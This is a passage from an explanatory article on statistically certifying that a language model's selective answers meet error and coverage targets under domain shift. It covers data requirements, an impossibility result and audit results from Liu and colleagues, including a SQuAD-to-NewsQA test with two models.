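0.40 + 0.40 × (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.25 − 0.10) = 61%.

A promise to answer 65% is impossible, however much data the user collects. Below the limit, the cost depends on the slack s, the distance between β and the largest possible share. Apart from constants and logarithms, certification needs about

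β/(κs)² labelled source examples and β/s² unlabelled target prompts,

where κ is how far the error rate of the last prompts answered exceeds α (0.15 here). Raising the promise from 50% to 60% reduces the slack from 11.3 to 1.3 points, which multiplies both requirements by about 87.

These amounts of data are enough if the user knows the density ratios. If the user knows only that no ratio exceeds some limit B, then possibly no amount is enough. Suppose there are a billion possible questions, and the model gets half of them right, with no pattern that anyone could learn. One target domain contains only the questions it gets right, and another contains only those it gets wrong. In both cases, covariate shift holds and every density ratio is 0 or 2.

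With a few thousand labelled source questions and a few thousand target prompts, the two samples almost certainly share no questions, so the two target domains look identical. A procedure that almost never certifies the second domain, as required, will therefore almost never certify the first, even though every answer there is right. A larger sample would not help if the pool of possible questions were larger too. Knowing the ratios would distinguish the domains, because the labelled questions with a ratio of 2 would all have right answers in the first domain and wrong answers in the second.

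Liu and colleagues prove that when α = β = 0.5 and B is at least 2, any valid procedure, at any sample size, refuses at least half of the time on some target domain that comfortably satisfies both promises.

In their practical version, the user divides prompts into K groups in advance. This adds the assumption that all prompts in a group have the same density ratio. The procedure estimates each group's ratio by counting, and makes the error test stricter to allow for mistakes in these estimates. If the ratio varies within a group and is higher for difficult prompts, the certificate can be wrong. The procedure issued false certificates in a simulation designed to create this problem.

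Covariate shift itself must also hold, so a certificate based on labels from one of the two hospitals could be false at the other.

### How often the procedure certifies anything

Liu and colleagues audited several procedures in 1,024 synthetic settings, combining four strengths of shift with 256 other configurations, and ran each at least 1,000 times with δ = 0.05:

| Procedure | Settings certified | Settings with significantly too many false certificates |
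|---|---|---|
| Known density ratios | 583 | 0 |
| Ratios estimated by group | 8 | 0 |
| Error limit without a promised share | 112 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Estimates used without a safety margin | 1,024 | 662 |
| Robust method for worst-case shifts | 0 | 0 |

The first two procedures issued no false certificates. Weighted conformal prediction fails here because it was designed for a different guarantee, which limits misses over all prompts.

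A user who has prompts from a new domain but no ratios can use only the procedure with estimated ratios. That procedure certified 0.8% of the settings in the grid. The grid is not a sample of real applications, so 0.8% is not a particular user's chance of success, but it makes sense to plan for refusal.

The main obstacle is the amount of data required. In one setting, the procedure with known ratios always certified with 16,384 source examples, while the one with estimated ratios needed 1,048,576 to do so and issued no certificates below 524,288. MedMCQA, a large exam dataset, has about 194,000 questions. Using more groups makes the assumption of equal ratios more plausible but requires more data. With 1,048,576 examples, the procedure always certified with 4 groups, did so 72% of the time with 8, and never did with 16.

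For most users, having experts check a random sample from the target domain would cost far less. If the cut-off is fixed in advance and the experts find no more than 12 mistakes in 200 answers, users can be 95% confident that the error rate at that cut-off is at most 10%.

The procedure also refused in a test on real text, with SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) as the source domain and NewsQA (questions about news articles) as the target domain. The required guarantees were an error rate of at most 10% and answers to at least 60% of questions. An answer counted as correct if its word overlap with a reference answer was at least 0.5. For both Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the procedure refused in all 1,000 repetitions because the error test failed.

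A procedure that almost always refuses would probably have refused here even if the error guarantees had been achievable, so its refusal is weak evidence that they were not. The target labels, which Liu and colleagues used only afterwards, provide better evidence. At a 10% error rate, Llama could have answered about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%, based on their confidence scores. Even at a 20% error rate, DeepSeek could have answered only about 53%. Without a safety margin, the estimates for Llama led to a certificate in 99.9% of repetitions, and about 28% of the certified answers were wrong.
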